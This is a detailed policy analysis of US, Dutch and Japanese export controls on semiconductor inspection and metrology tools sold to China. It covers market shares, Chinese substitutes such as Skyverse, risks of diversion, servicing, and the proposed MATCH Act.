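| Tool type | World sales, 2024 | Main American suppliers | Main suppliers in Japan, the Netherlands and Israel | Weight of the objection |
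|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resolution optical inspection of patterned wafers | $3.84bn | KLA, far ahead; Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech | Low |
| Mask inspection | $1.81bn | KLA | Lasertec | Low for ordinary masks, high for EUV |
| Coarser inspection of patterned wafers, including for packaging | $1.46bn | KLA, Onto | Camtek | High |
| Unpatterned-wafer inspection | $1.44bn | KLA, far ahead | Hitachi High-Tech | Fairly low |
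| Electron-beam inspection and defect review | $1.39bn | Applied Materials, KLA | ASML, Hitachi High-Tech | Moderate |
| Optical measurement of feature shape | $1.30bn | KLA, Onto | Nova | High |
| Overlay metrology | $0.91bn | KLA | ASML | High without Dutch controls |
| Critical-dimension electron microscopes | $0.87bn | Applied Materials | Hitachi High-Tech, the leader | High |
| Film-thickness measurement | $0.53bn | KLA, Onto | Nova | High |

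The objection is weakest for the optical tools that search patterned wafers for very small defects. They are the largest category, with more than a quarter of all sales, and they find most of the defects that factories study to improve yield. A factory that lost access to KLA's best models could buy from Hitachi High-Tech or use slow electron-beam tools, but it would struggle to inspect as many wafers at the same sensitivity.

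KLA is also hard to replace in mask inspection. Sectally's *KLAC · KLA Corporation*, an automated company profile that lists KLA's 2026 investor day among its sources, gives KLA more than 80 per cent of that market. Dafinchi's *KLAC (2025 - Q4)*, a summary of KLA's July 2025 call with investors, reported that KLA expected record mask inspection revenue that year, partly because of China's growing mask industry. If Chinese mask makers had a good alternative, they would probably buy less from KLA. The exception is inspection of EUV masks with EUV light, where Lasertec leads. BIS already controls EUV mask inspection tools countrywide, and Chinese factories have no EUV scanners to use the masks in.

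US critical-dimension microscopes would be much easier to replace, because Hitachi High-Tech leads that market. A US control would cost Applied Materials sales while Chinese factories kept buying from Hitachi. A control on film and shape measurement tools would have a similar problem, because Nova, an Israeli company, specialises in them and the technique depends less on one company's optics than high-resolution inspection does.

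Applied Materials said in December 2022 that it had more than half of the market for electron-beam systems. In *Applied Materials Lost Share Across Key Semiconductor Equipment Markets in 2025*, Castellano (2026) recalled disputing the impression this gave, because KLA dominated inspection and metrology as a whole and optical tools were gaining ground. Both claims can be true, because electron-beam tools made up only 17.7 per cent of the process-control market in 2025, by Yole's count. Half of that is about 9 per cent, close to the share that Castellano gives Applied Materials overall.

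If both American companies had to stop selling electron-beam tools to China, ASML and Hitachi High-Tech would be the obvious replacements. The American position may be getting stronger. KLA told investors in January 2026 that it was gaining share in electron-beam tools, mask inspection and its main optical inspection line, according to Statementdog's *科磊 (KLAC) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. KLA has an interest in saying so, but Castellano also found that every major competitor lost share in 2025.

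### The Dutch licence requirement

ASML is the most important foreign supplier of overlay tools, and since 1 April 2025 it has needed a Dutch licence to export the more accurate ones. The *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025), which sets this rule, repeats the American limits on patterned-wafer inspection and overlay tools almost word for word.

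According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever export controls on advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment to be tightened* (2025), the Dutch requirement for these tools covers every destination outside the EU, and officials approve or refuse each application case by case. The American requirement depends on the buyer.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned-wafer inspection | 21 nm or less | 21 nm or less | Not among the 2023 items |
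| Overlay metrology | 0.5 nm or better | 0.5 nm or better | Not among the 2023 items |
| Wafer-shape metrology; optical film and shape metrology | Listed | Not listed | Not among the 2023 items |
| Mask inspection | EUV masks | Not listed | Listed |
| Chinese buyers for which a listed tool needs a licence | Footnote 5 entities and advanced-node factories; every buyer for EUV mask inspection | Every buyer | Every buyer |

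A Chinese factory that makes only chips for washing machines can buy a controlled overlay tool from KLA without a licence, but ASML needs a licence to sell it a similar tool. For these two types of tool, ASML faces the stricter rule, which is the reverse of the usual complaint about unfair foreign competition. A countrywide US licence requirement for them would put KLA on the same footing as ASML rather than at a disadvantage.

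How equal the Dutch and US controls would be in practice depends on how often each government approves sales. If the Dutch government approves nearly every sale to mature-node factories and the US government refuses or delays many, ASML gains. The Dutch minister, Reinette Klever, cited growing security risks from uncontrolled exports but also said it was important not to disrupt the chip industry unnecessarily. According to the gazette, the new requirement affects very few companies and a small part of their products.

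The Dutch rule is narrower than the American one in other ways. Unlike the American entry for inspection and overlay tools, the Dutch entry does not mention components. The Dutch software and technology entries refer only to other equipment, such as scanners and deposition tools. Other European export rules could still apply to a particular shipment.

The licence requirement also remains part of Dutch law rather than EU law. In November 2025 the EU added several items from the Dutch list to its common control list, including EUV pellicles (thin membranes that protect masks). The Dutch update, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025), kept the paragraphs on inspection and overlay tools unchanged in national law. A German or Belgian company that developed a competing tool would not need a licence under the Dutch rule.

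### Japan and Israel

Japan's controls leave a larger gap. In July 2023, Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its control list. *Export Control Guide for Semiconductor Equipment Makers* (Hamamoto, 2026) groups them into nine areas, including lithography, etching, deposition and cleaning. The only inspection tools among the 23 types are for masks. Exporters can use bulk licences for 42 countries and regions but need an individual licence for each sale to China. Hamamoto's company sells export-control software, so it benefits if readers find the rules difficult, but his outline of the list is straightforward.

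In 2023, Japan made much the same distinction as the United States, controlling etch and deposition tools but not wafer inspection tools. Its list does not restrict Hitachi High-Tech's critical-dimension microscopes or wafer inspection tools, although Japanese catch-all rules may still stop a particular sale, such as one to a military buyer. A US control on exports of either type of tool to all of China would be much weaker unless Japan adopted a similar one.

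A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, is meant to address such gaps. According to Hamamoto, the Senate version would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent countrywide controls on the equipment it covers, after which the United States would claim jurisdiction over their companies' sales to certain factories. A House committee extended the period to 240 days. Neither version had become law by 30 July 2026.

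Israel matters because Nova and Camtek are based there, and KLA and Applied Materials both have plants there. Israel does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but CSET counts it among the countries that closely coordinate their controls with the Arrangement. That coordination does not cover mainstream wafer inspection or metrology tools, because the Wassenaar list has no entry for them.

US law reaches more directly into Israel than into the Netherlands or Japan. BIS left Israel off its December 2024 list of exempt partner countries, so an Israeli tool of the kind described in 3B993 can need a US licence if the buyer is a Footnote 5 entity. The rule is looser for film and shape tools, Nova's speciality, which fall under 3B994. In December 2024 BIS exempted at least some foreign-owned makers of these tools. If BIS imposed a countrywide control on film and shape tools, KLA and Onto would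 lose orders to Nova unless BIS extended its jurisdiction to foreign-made ones at the same time, as it did for the etch and deposition tools in 3B001.

American companies can also replace their US-made tools with tools they make abroad. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told investors in 2020 that a new US rule would affect tools from California, but that the company also manufactured in Israel and Singapore. CSET found that the overseas share of floor space in KLA's main properties rose from zero in 2005 to 67 per cent in 2020.

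Researchers disagree about how far export controls caused this. CSET pointed to older reasons, such as engineering talent in Israel and customers in East Asia. In late 2024, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put more emphasis on the controls. It found that the three largest American toolmakers' equipment sales to China were 1.6 times exports of such equipment from the United States in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that already has a plant in Singapore for other reasons can easily move more work there when rules change. BIS has since extended its rules to many foreign-made tools, which makes this kind of avoidance harder.

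### What Chinese companies can supply

Skyverse, based in Shenzhen, sells process-control tools for inspecting unpatterned and patterned wafers and for measuring overlay, film thickness, feature shape and wafer flatness. It added electron-beam and X-ray tools to its catalogue in 2025. But a catalogue listing is weak evidence that a factory can rely on a tool, because a toolmaker can announce a machine years before it works well enough for production. Even after delivery, engineers may run the machine beside a proven tool for months, comparing the defects each finds, before they use its results to decide which wafers to hold back.

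Skyverse says its products go from a feasibility study through alpha and beta machines to volume production, and that customers test equipment strictly before using it at scale. The evidence varies from product to product.

| Stage | What it shows | Skyverse tools for which there is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The company offers the tool | Electron-beam tool for line widths; X-ray tools for deep memory structures and for voids in copper connections |
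| Delivered and paid for | At least one customer has bought it | Dark-field inspection; fourth-generation unpatterned inspection; third-generation overlay |
| Qualified for volume production | A factory depends on it to make chips for sale | No public result for a named factory and process generation |

Skyverse named the three tools in the middle row among the sources of its revenue growth in 2025, so it is certainly selling them. It also says that its products support customers' volume production, which is probably true of some of them. But it doesn't name the node, so the claim could describe a tool that checks bare wafers for particles at a mature-node factory, or one that finds the smallest defects at SMIC. The two would affect the American position very differently.

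The word "advanced" causes confusion here too, because Skyverse's report places the boundary between mature and advanced chips at 28 nanometres, while US rules place it at 16/14. In the report, Skyverse describes optical inspection in general as suitable for all processes of 28 nanometres and below, but says only that its own dark-field tool detects "nanometre-scale" defects, without giving a minimum size. A buyer would need that figure to compare the tool with KLA's, and an official would need it to judge whether China already makes an equivalent to the tools in 3B993.

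Other Chinese companies make some of these tools. RSIC, in Shanghai, makes tools that measure films and feature shapes. Jingce began with display-panel testing and now sells film, shape and electron-beam tools. Dongfang Jingyuan, in Beijing, focuses on electron-beam inspection and line-width measurement. China therefore has at least one company working on nearly every important type of tool, although none is close to KLA in size.

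Skyverse's revenue rose by 49 per cent in 2025 to 2.05 billion yuan, or about $285 million. Skyverse quotes Yole's estimate that China's process-control market was worth $4.45 billion that year, which gives the company a share of at most about 6 per cent. It spent 32 per cent of its revenue, about $91 million, on research and development. KLA spent $399 million on research and development in the June quarter of 2026, and at that rate it spends as much in about three weeks as Skyverse did in a year. KLA's spending also covers other product lines, but most of its business is process control.

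Skyverse reported a small profit for 2025, but without one-off items such as subsidies and investment gains it would have lost 123 million yuan. Its operations also used 862 million yuan more cash than they brought in. A company growing this fast often needs cash for parts and unfinished machines, and Skyverse has found investors willing to provide it. Its net assets more than doubled during the year, an increase far larger than its profit.

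周 and 李 (2026), analysts at Soochow Securities, put the domestic share of China's inspection and metrology market below 25 per cent. They gave the same upper limit for lithography, cleaning and photoresist equipment, and the actual share for inspection and metrology could be much lower. Skyverse itself calls the domestic share low and says that KLA still has the largest share in China.

The share will probably rise. *光学+电子束+X 光一站式布局领先* (郭, 吕 and 汤, 2026), a Huatai Securities report, forecast that Skyverse's revenue would reach 6.5 billion yuan in 2028. That would equal about 20 per cent of China's 2025 process-control market, but only about 12 per cent of the 2028 market if the market keeps growing at its recent rate of about 19 per cent a year. The report rated Skyverse's stock a buy, so its forecast may well be optimistic.

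Chinese memory makers may already be further along in replacing US tools. On KLA's July 2026 call, a Bank of America analyst supposed that they spent most of their process-control money with local suppliers. Wallace did not confirm or deny this. He said process control was hard to enter because customers wanted many different tools in small numbers, and much of the value lay in algorithms and in what a supplier learned at leading factories. KLA also has 1,600 to 1,700 applications engineers who help customers use its machines.

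His explanation is self-interested, but it fits the evidence reasonably well. A new competitor can build a good optical system and still lack the years of production data needed to tell harmful defects from harmless marks. Chinese toolmakers can collect that data only if Chinese factories give them access to production lines.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitution

Critics of export controls argue that each new restriction leads China to build its own tools sooner. 周 and 李 support this view, writing that foreign sanctions had strengthened the case for self-reliance, that domestic tools were replacing foreign ones faster, and that Chinese factories would increasingly prefer domestic equipment as they expanded. They estimated that the domestic share of all chipmaking equipment rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 20 per cent in 2024, and expected it to reach 22 per cent in 2025.

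The policy is much older than the controls. CSIS traced it to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. A 2015 roadmap set targets, such as supplying half the process equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips from domestic sources before 2020, and 30 per cent for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. Naura, one of China's largest toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the October 2022 controls. Skyverse's state-linked backers include a fund managed by a state investment group, which owns 8.3 per cent of the company, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which owns 2.9 per cent.

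CSIS found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew extremely fast from 2015, then somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls of 2022 and 2023 had caused a boom, spending should have grown faster after them. CSIS suggested that the controls made China more eager to replace foreign tools but also made this harder by cutting off American components and expertise.

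Fast growth from a small base tends to slow anyway, so the figures cannot show what would have happened without controls. CSIS acknowledged that its data allowed other explanations, such as Chinese factories stockpiling foreign machines before the rules tightened, which would have temporarily reduced orders for domestic ones. The figures also leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, and they are weak evidence about inspection in particular because they cover toolmakers of every kind.

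Sales at Skyverse, the one company compared here, did not obviously surge after BIS listed mainstream inspection and metrology tools. They grew by 55 per cent in 2024 and by 49 per cent in 2025, the first full year after the listing. But the listing by itself added few new licence requirements for sales from the United States, and Skyverse probably took many of its 2025 orders before the rule. A countrywide control would be a much bigger shock to the market and could have a different effect.

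The best evidence that controls encourage substitution comes from the memory maker YMTC. According to a press report cited by CSIS, more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers were working full-time in 2019 to remove American technology from the company's supply chain. No significant US control applied to YMTC then, but Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from American chips the year before, and YMTC feared it would be next.

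This evidence supports the critics' claim that controls push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, but it weakens their case for keeping current controls narrow. If Chinese factories respond to the risk of future controls, they already have a reason to help Skyverse, even while KLA can still sell to them freely. CSIS concluded that partial controls have nearly all the drawbacks of strict ones and relatively few of the benefits, and that no change in US policy would persuade China to give up its goal.

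A Chinese chip factory may want a domestic supplier of process control tools and still be unwilling to rely on an unproven tool to inspect its current wafers. While a mature-node factory can buy from KLA, choosing a Skyverse machine exposes its engineers to an immediate risk for only a long-term benefit. If KLA's tools became hard to obtain, many more factories would have to accept that risk. Chinese toolmakers would then gain production data as well as the larger home market that the Semiconductor Industry Association warned about. Requiring licences but approving them quickly would have less of this effect than refusing them, though uncertainty about approvals would still favour local suppliers.

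The factories that a countrywide control would add are the ones best able to switch to Chinese tools. CSIS found that Chinese equipment was almost entirely confined to older chip generations in 2024, where it was becoming more competitive with foreign tools. A 28-nanometre factory can replace a film-thickness or unpatterned-wafer tool with a Chinese one much more easily than SMIC's advanced lines can replace KLA's best optical inspection tools. The risk of substitution is therefore a strong objection to a countrywide control on everything in 3B993 and 3B994. It is a much weaker objection to one that covers only the most sensitive optical inspection tools, because no Chinese company has shown that it can make an equivalent and few mature-node factories need one.

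## Whether controls on named buyers are enough

Defenders of the present rules argue that a countrywide control would add little, because American companies already need a licence to supply inspection tools to advanced-node factories, to Entity List companies, and to factories whose products they cannot determine. BIS can also name a new factory whenever it learns that the factory makes advanced chips. Critics reply that a tool sold without a licence to a mature-node factory may later be moved elsewhere, and that the factory itself may start making advanced chips.

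Semiliterate's *The Debate Over Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment to China*, an essay written before the October 2022 rules, argued for controls on select tools and on specific companies such as SMIC, in coordination with allies, because broader controls would cost American toolmakers the sales that pay for their research. But it counted many inspection and metrology tools among those with a single supplier, so its argument does not clearly favour leaving them uncontrolled. It also noted that a 2008 report from the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had found controls focused on Chinese end users ineffective.

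### What a seller can find out

If an unlisted factory places an order with KLA and says it makes 28-nanometre chips, KLA can ask which processes the factory runs and compare the answer with public announcements and the rest of the order. The order is weak evidence of what the factory makes, because a 28-nanometre factory may have good reason to want a tool that can find much smaller defects.

After delivering a tool, KLA may learn more about what the customer is making. Engineers need to know the pattern on each layer to set up an inspection, and wiring that repeats every 40 nanometres could not come from an ordinary 28-nanometre process. But the customer's own engineers can write later inspection recipes without showing them to KLA.

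The factory may also start making more advanced chips, because it can use much of its 28-nanometre equipment to make 14- or 7-nanometre chips with extra patterning steps. It could buy inspection tools without a licence, run a 28-nanometre process for two years and then convert part of the building to 14- or 7-nanometre production.

McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, told a House subcommittee that something like this was already happening. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had worked on export controls at the White House, he pointed to new SMIC factories in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. Their public descriptions refer to 28-nanometre chips, but he said evidence, which he did not cite, suggested that they were pushing well below that. If he is right, a seller who trusted the public descriptions misjudged these factories, but broke the rules only if it had reason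 to know better.

US law already covers conversion and resale. Moving an American tool to another factory in China, or putting it to a new use there, counts as a transfer and can require the same licence as an export. Defenders of controls on named buyers can therefore argue that the US should respond to diversion by enforcing these rules rather than by controlling more tools.

American officials cannot easily check where a tool in China is or what it is used for. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from a think tank that studies AI policy, notes that inspections in China need permission from the state. A group of House lawmakers made the same complaint in early 2026 and said a visit could take weeks or months to arrange, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). A factory with that much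 warning could move a tool or delete the recipes that would show what the tool had been inspecting.

### Two processes on one site

BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a company can have a mature-node factory next door to an advanced one. The red flag for physically connected buildings works fairly well for etch tools, because every wafer passes through them many times and it would be impractical for two unconnected buildings to share them.

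Inspection tools are easier to share between buildings than etch tools because factories inspect only a sample of their wafers. In an invented example, an advanced-node building starts 10,000 wafers a month and etches each one 60 times, or 600,000 etch passes a month. If it inspects one wafer in 50 at each of 20 steps, it needs 4,000 inspections a month, or about 130 a day. Staff could take that many wafers to the building next door in sealed carriers, by van if necessary.

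This would slow the factory and expose the wafers to contamination, which could create new defects. Engineers could reduce the contamination risk by discarding the samples after inspection, but then they could not follow the same wafer through later steps. The arrangement would suit the early months of yield learning better than routine production.

Using a tool in a mature-node building for advanced production would also be very hard to detect, because the tool would never leave the building where KLA delivered it. An American official would have to read the machine's records to notice. No public evidence shows that SMIC or anyone else does this, but the possibility weakens the assumption that such a tool serves only mature-node production.

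Reselling a tool carries more risk of discovery. The new owner has to install and calibrate a delicate machine, and will eventually want spare parts and software. If the original buyer has a service contract, KLA's engineers may notice that the machine is gone. Servicing tools at permitted factories therefore gives the seller, and potentially the US government, some information about where they are.

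### What KLA has sold to China

KLA's sales show how much trade the rules have left open, though not how much of it reached advanced production.

| KLA fiscal year, ending in June | Revenue from China | Share of KLA's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1.8bn | 26% |
| 2022 | $2.66bn | 29% |
| 2023 | $2.87bn | 27% |
| 2024 | $4.20bn | 43% |
| 2025 | $4.04bn | 33% |
| 2026, first nine months | About $3.1bn | 31% |

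The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from KLA's accounts, as reproduced in edgar.tools' *SEGMENT REPORTING AND GEOGRAPHIC INFORMATION*. The other figures combine the quarterly series in OpenCapital's *China — Revenue* with company totals from TickerGate's *KLA (KLAC) Revenue & Revenue Breakdown* and I-Connect007. The 2021 figure is less exact because it was calculated backwards from a growth rate. In the last quarter of the series, January to March 2026, KLA's revenue from China was $830 million, about 24 per cent of its reported total of $3.415 billion.

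KLA's revenue from China was about $13.4 billion between October 2022, when the first controls appeared, and March 2026. The total includes servicing and some products other than process control. It also includes sales to foreign-owned factories in China, because KLA assigns revenue by shipping destination.

KLA's dollar sales to China are a better guide to Chinese demand than China's share of its total sales. The share's jump to 43 per cent in 2024 exaggerates the change in demand. Sales to China rose by 46 per cent that year, but sales everywhere else fell by 26 per cent. If the other markets had held steady, China's share would have reached only about 35 per cent. In 2025, China's share fell by ten points, but sales to China fell by only 4 per cent.

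The $1.3 billion increase may have come from Chinese factories buying early because they expected tighter rules. McGuire described a clear case of this in lithography, where China bought 90 of ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. KLA's quarterly sales to China fit this explanation. They rose from $711 million in the spring of 2023 to about $1.03 billion that summer, stayed near or above $1 billion until the end of 2024, and dropped to $793 million in the quarter after the December 2024 rule.

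KLA's sales in China in early 2025 were about 20 per cent lower than a year before, which qualifies the report in Fortune that they held up. They recovered to a record $1.27 billion by the summer.

Another explanation is that China was building many mature-node factories. According to McGuire, almost 60 per cent of the mature-chip factories that started production worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. New factories need a full set of inspection tools at the start and then buy fewer. KLA expected its sales in China to fall in 2025 while mature-node customers absorbed the tools they had bought, according to Fintool's summary of its results.

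Buyers may be both stockpiling tools and building mature-node factories. Neither rules out diversion, because mature-node factories are the most likely route for it. To tell the three apart, an analyst would need to know which factories bought the tools and how many wafers each processed.

Unlike KLA, Lam Research mainly sells etch and deposition tools, some of which need a licence for every Chinese buyer. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) put China's share of Lam's revenue at 43 per cent in the September 2025 quarter, when KLA's was about 40 per cent. A year later Lam's figure was 35 per cent, or $2.89 billion in one quarter. Broader controls on etch and deposition have therefore not kept Lam out of China, and high Chinese sales at KLA do not by themselves show that the controls on its tools are too loose.

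### The cost of the December 2024 rule to KLA

KLA estimated that the December 2024 rule would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $500 million, according to TrendForce's *Chip Equipment Giant KLA Predicts 20% Drop in China Sales for 2025* (2024). Quartr's *KLA (KLAC) Wells Fargo 8th Annual TMT Summit summary* (2026) attributes 70 per cent of the loss to machines and 30 per cent to services. By January 2025, KLA had added a margin of plus or minus $100 million to the estimate. Its backlog of undelivered orders had fallen by about $900 million, and according to Fintool, about half of that was orders KLA removed because of the rule.

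A loss of half a billion dollars is about 11 per cent of KLA's sales to China in calendar year 2024. The new tool entries added few licence requirements for direct sales from the United States, so most of the loss probably came from the restrictions on buyers that BIS named and from the extension of US rules to tools shipped from foreign plants. McGuire said that overseas subsidiaries of American and allied companies had until then been able to sell certain equipment to some Entity List factories without a licence.

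Defenders of buyer-based controls can fairly cite this as evidence that naming factories works, since it cost KLA a large amount of business without a countrywide control. Critics can fairly respond that KLA still expected to sell so much to these buyers two years after the end-use control took effect, so that control alone left a good deal of trade open until BIS acted. Not all of the $500 million was for advanced production, however, because BIS also listed some factories that did not make advanced chips.

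KLA expected its Chinese revenue to fall by about 20 per cent in 2025, but its quarterly figures add up to a fall of roughly a tenth, from about $4.4 billion in 2024 to $4.0 billion in 2025. The rule may have cost KLA less than $500 million, perhaps because BIS issued licences faster than the company feared, or permitted factories may have bought more than it expected. If those factories did buy more, the totals are not enough to establish whether they needed the tools for their own use.

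### Unlisted subsidiaries and affiliates

Controls on named buyers work only if the names keep up with the companies. McGuire listed several that he thought had slipped through:

- Huawei-linked factories, often across the street from factories already on the Entity List;
- SMIC's newer sites;
- subsidiaries of the memory maker YMTC that he said helped their parent buy restricted equipment;
- GTX Semiconductor, which he called a "cut out" for a listed research centre.

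He added that BIS had not listed CXMT and treated some listed subsidiaries, including SMIC's in Tianjin, more leniently than their parents. A listing therefore creates a licence requirement but does not always lead to a refusal.

BIS wrote the affiliates rule of September 2025, with its 50 per cent ownership test, to deal with subsidiaries like these, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027.

If the rule returned, it would close part of the gap. Suppose a listed chipmaker owns 60 per cent of a new factory and an unlisted city investment fund owns the rest. KLA would need a licence to supply the factory. If the chipmaker sold the fund an 11 per cent stake in the factory, it would keep 49 per cent and the factory would fall outside the rule, though the same engineers might still run it.

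The rule would not cover CXMT's subsidiaries either, unless BIS listed CXMT itself or the subsidiaries were at least half owned by another listed company. It also might not cover the looser networks that IAPS says Huawei has used to get around controls on buyers. An ownership test is easy to apply, but companies can just as easily arrange their ownership to avoid it.

A countrywide control avoids the problem because a seller does not need to know who owns the factory. McGuire argued for such a control partly for this reason, saying a list of companies could not keep pace with China's construction and complicated corporate structures.

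### Evidence of diversion

Evidence could show that inspection tools in particular had reached restricted production. The clearest would be a tool found, by its serial number, at a factory other than the one KLA supplied. Machine records might show recipes for patterns too fine for the factory's declared process. Service logs might show that a tool had disappeared or suddenly needed parts at another address.

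Order sizes could also help. A mature-node factory that starts 40,000 wafers a month might need three sensitive tools, as in the earlier example. If it ordered ten, it might be planning to expand or buying for someone else. KLA can see such an order, and BIS can if it asks, but outsiders usually cannot.

The public evidence falls well short of tracing an inspection tool from one factory to another. IAPS gives an example of Huawei using affiliated companies, but it concerns lithography machines. Fuller's account of SMIC ordering equipment in the name of its older factories comes closest, but it does not follow an inspection tool between factories. McGuire had good reason to cite such a case in his testimony and did not. That does not show that diversion is rare, since the companies involved would hide it and American officials may keep what they know secret. But for now, the case for a countrywide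 control on inspection tools rests more on buyers' opportunity and motive to divert them than on known transfers.

Open sales may have mattered more than secret ones. McGuire cited a House committee's finding that five Chinese factories now under comprehensive US controls, including SMIC Beijing and YMTC, were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. The factories bought directly from the toolmakers, and some purchases may have been made under a licence or before the buyer was controlled. BIS could have stopped many of these sales without a countrywide control by naming factories sooner and refusing more licences.

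### Tools already installed

A countrywide export control would not remove the tools already in Chinese factories. KLA's revenue from China was about $5.3 billion between July 2020 and September 2022, just before the first controls. Chinese factories can keep using the tools they bought in that period, and mature-node factories can also keep using those they have bought since.

Controls can reach tools already installed mainly through servicing. Inspection tools need calibration, software updates and replacement light sources, and one that drifts out of adjustment may miss defects or report false ones. US rules already stop Americans from servicing equipment at advanced-node factories without a licence. According to McGuire, all American companies halted on-site and remote support there. KLA's loss estimate includes about $150 million of services, so the December 2024 rule probably extended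 the servicing restrictions to a substantial number of installed machines.

McGuire's account of SMIC South, China's most advanced factory, raises doubt about how much these controls achieve. He described it as completely cut off from US technology, but said that tools and maintenance from allied countries had helped such factories keep running, expand and improve their yields. If so, losing KLA's support has not stopped SMIC South from improving its yields, though they might have risen faster with KLA's help. SMIC's engineers may have kept the old machines working, bought others from Japan, or found defects by slower methods.

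McGuire wanted to restrict servicing by foreign companies as well. He proposed that BIS presume advanced factories had obtained their equipment illegally, and then require anyone servicing it to have a licence. He expected this to degrade China's existing capacity.

@lithos_graphein argued in November 2026 that ending service on lithography tools would backfire. China has about 350 immersion scanners, and once ASML's engineers left, a local toolmaker could take over servicing, study the machines part by part and collect the data they generate. The writer thinks this data is what China most lacks for building its own scanners.

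The same could happen with inspection tools, where production data is also a large part of a supplier's advantage. But American service has already ended at the advanced factories, so Chinese engineers have for some time been free to learn what they can from the KLA machines there. Ending service at mature-node factories would give them many more machines to study, and KLA would lose track of where those machines are.

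### Proposals to go countrywide

A countrywide licence requirement would not by itself prevent diversion. If BIS approved most sales to mature-node factories, those factories would still receive the tools, and a dishonest buyer could still share or move them. BIS would gain a record of each sale and could attach conditions. It would have to refuse many applications to stop diversion, and that would also deprive mature-node factories of tools they have good reason to buy.

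McGuire accepted this consequence and recommended a policy of denial. He put forward two countrywide controls that a House committee had already proposed, one on all equipment able to process 300-millimetre wafers and one on everything in 3B993 and 3B994. He wanted the first to slow China's production of mature chips as well as advanced ones, because he feared that China would come to dominate the mature-chip market. The case for narrow controls assumes that the United States wants to leave mature-node production alone. McGuire wanted to slow it, so he had no reason to object that factories use inspection tools at every chip generation.

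His two proposals would cover different inspection tools. The second would cover the sensitive wafer inspection, overlay and optical measurement tools that BIS listed in December 2024, but not line-width microscopes or bare-wafer inspection. The first would probably add those, although its wording fits process control poorly, because inspection tools examine wafers rather than process them. Neither would clearly cover ordinary mask inspection tools, one of KLA's strongest markets, because they handle masks instead of wafers.

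In support of broad controls, McGuire also said that five large American, Dutch and Japanese companies held the entire market for the most advanced inspection and metrology tools. That overstates their share because it leaves out Hitachi High-Tech, Lasertec and Nova.

In their letter, House lawmakers led by John Moolenaar and Brian Mast asked the administration for countrywide controls on "chokepoint" equipment, its components and its servicing. IBS Electronics' summary of the letter stresses lithography, which the lawmakers called the most important chokepoint, and does not mention inspection or metrology. The lawmakers' argument about weak enforcement would still apply to inspection tools.

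The MATCH Act would put such controls into law. In *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), Senator Pete Ricketts' office described the bill's target as equipment that adversaries cannot build themselves, and said the bill would close loopholes in servicing and in controls on specific companies. By that test, high-resolution optical inspection is a better candidate than film-thickness measurement, which Chinese companies already offer. The summary of covered equipment in ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists metrology tools along with lithography, deposition and etch tools. It does not list inspection separately, but people in the industry often use "metrology" for both.

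The House and Senate texts differ in how they would settle the list and bring allies along:

| Version | Main provision |
|---|---|
| House, as introduced | Agencies jointly identify the covered equipment and factories, and send Congress a list |
| House committee substitute, April 2026 | Agencies must explain and certify any decision that a listed item is not a "key chokepoint" |
| Senate, as introduced | Allies may adopt countrywide controls or policies with the same practical effect |

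The first provision is in the House bill (U.S. Congress), the second in the House substitute (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), and the third in the Senate bill (U.S. Congress). Under the House substitute, listing metrology would not guarantee a control, since the agencies could still decide that a particular tool was not a chokepoint. But they would have to show their analysis, which BIS did not do when it chose its 21-nanometre threshold.

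If allies missed the bill's deadline, the Commerce Department would extend its jurisdiction to foreign tools that use American software, technology or components, according to the Office of Rep. Goodlander's *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* judged that virtually every advanced chipmaking tool uses at least one of these, in some cases through its metrology subsystems or process-control algorithms. The extension could cover Japanese inspection-tool suppliers that neither the US nor the Japanese list now restricts.

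The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, only 20 days after its introduction in the House, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). By July, supporters were trying to attach it and two bills on AI chips to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing called a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and a Senate committee had each passed a defence bill, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

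Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding the chip measures to the defence bill on 3 December 2026 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that the negotiators needed no further approvals after Scott's. They had also softened the servicing provision, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China but would not be banned from doing so. The MATCH Act was not law as of 5 December. Faisal expected congressional leaders to release the defence package within days, and its final equipment list will determine whether KLA needs a licence to sell inspection tools to mature-node factories.

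## Why the rules took this form

BIS could have put inspection tools under a countrywide control in October 2022, October 2023 or December 2024 without an act of Congress, but each time it chose something narrower. The later debate over whether those choices were wise does not show why BIS made them, because officials may have had reasons that neither side has stressed.

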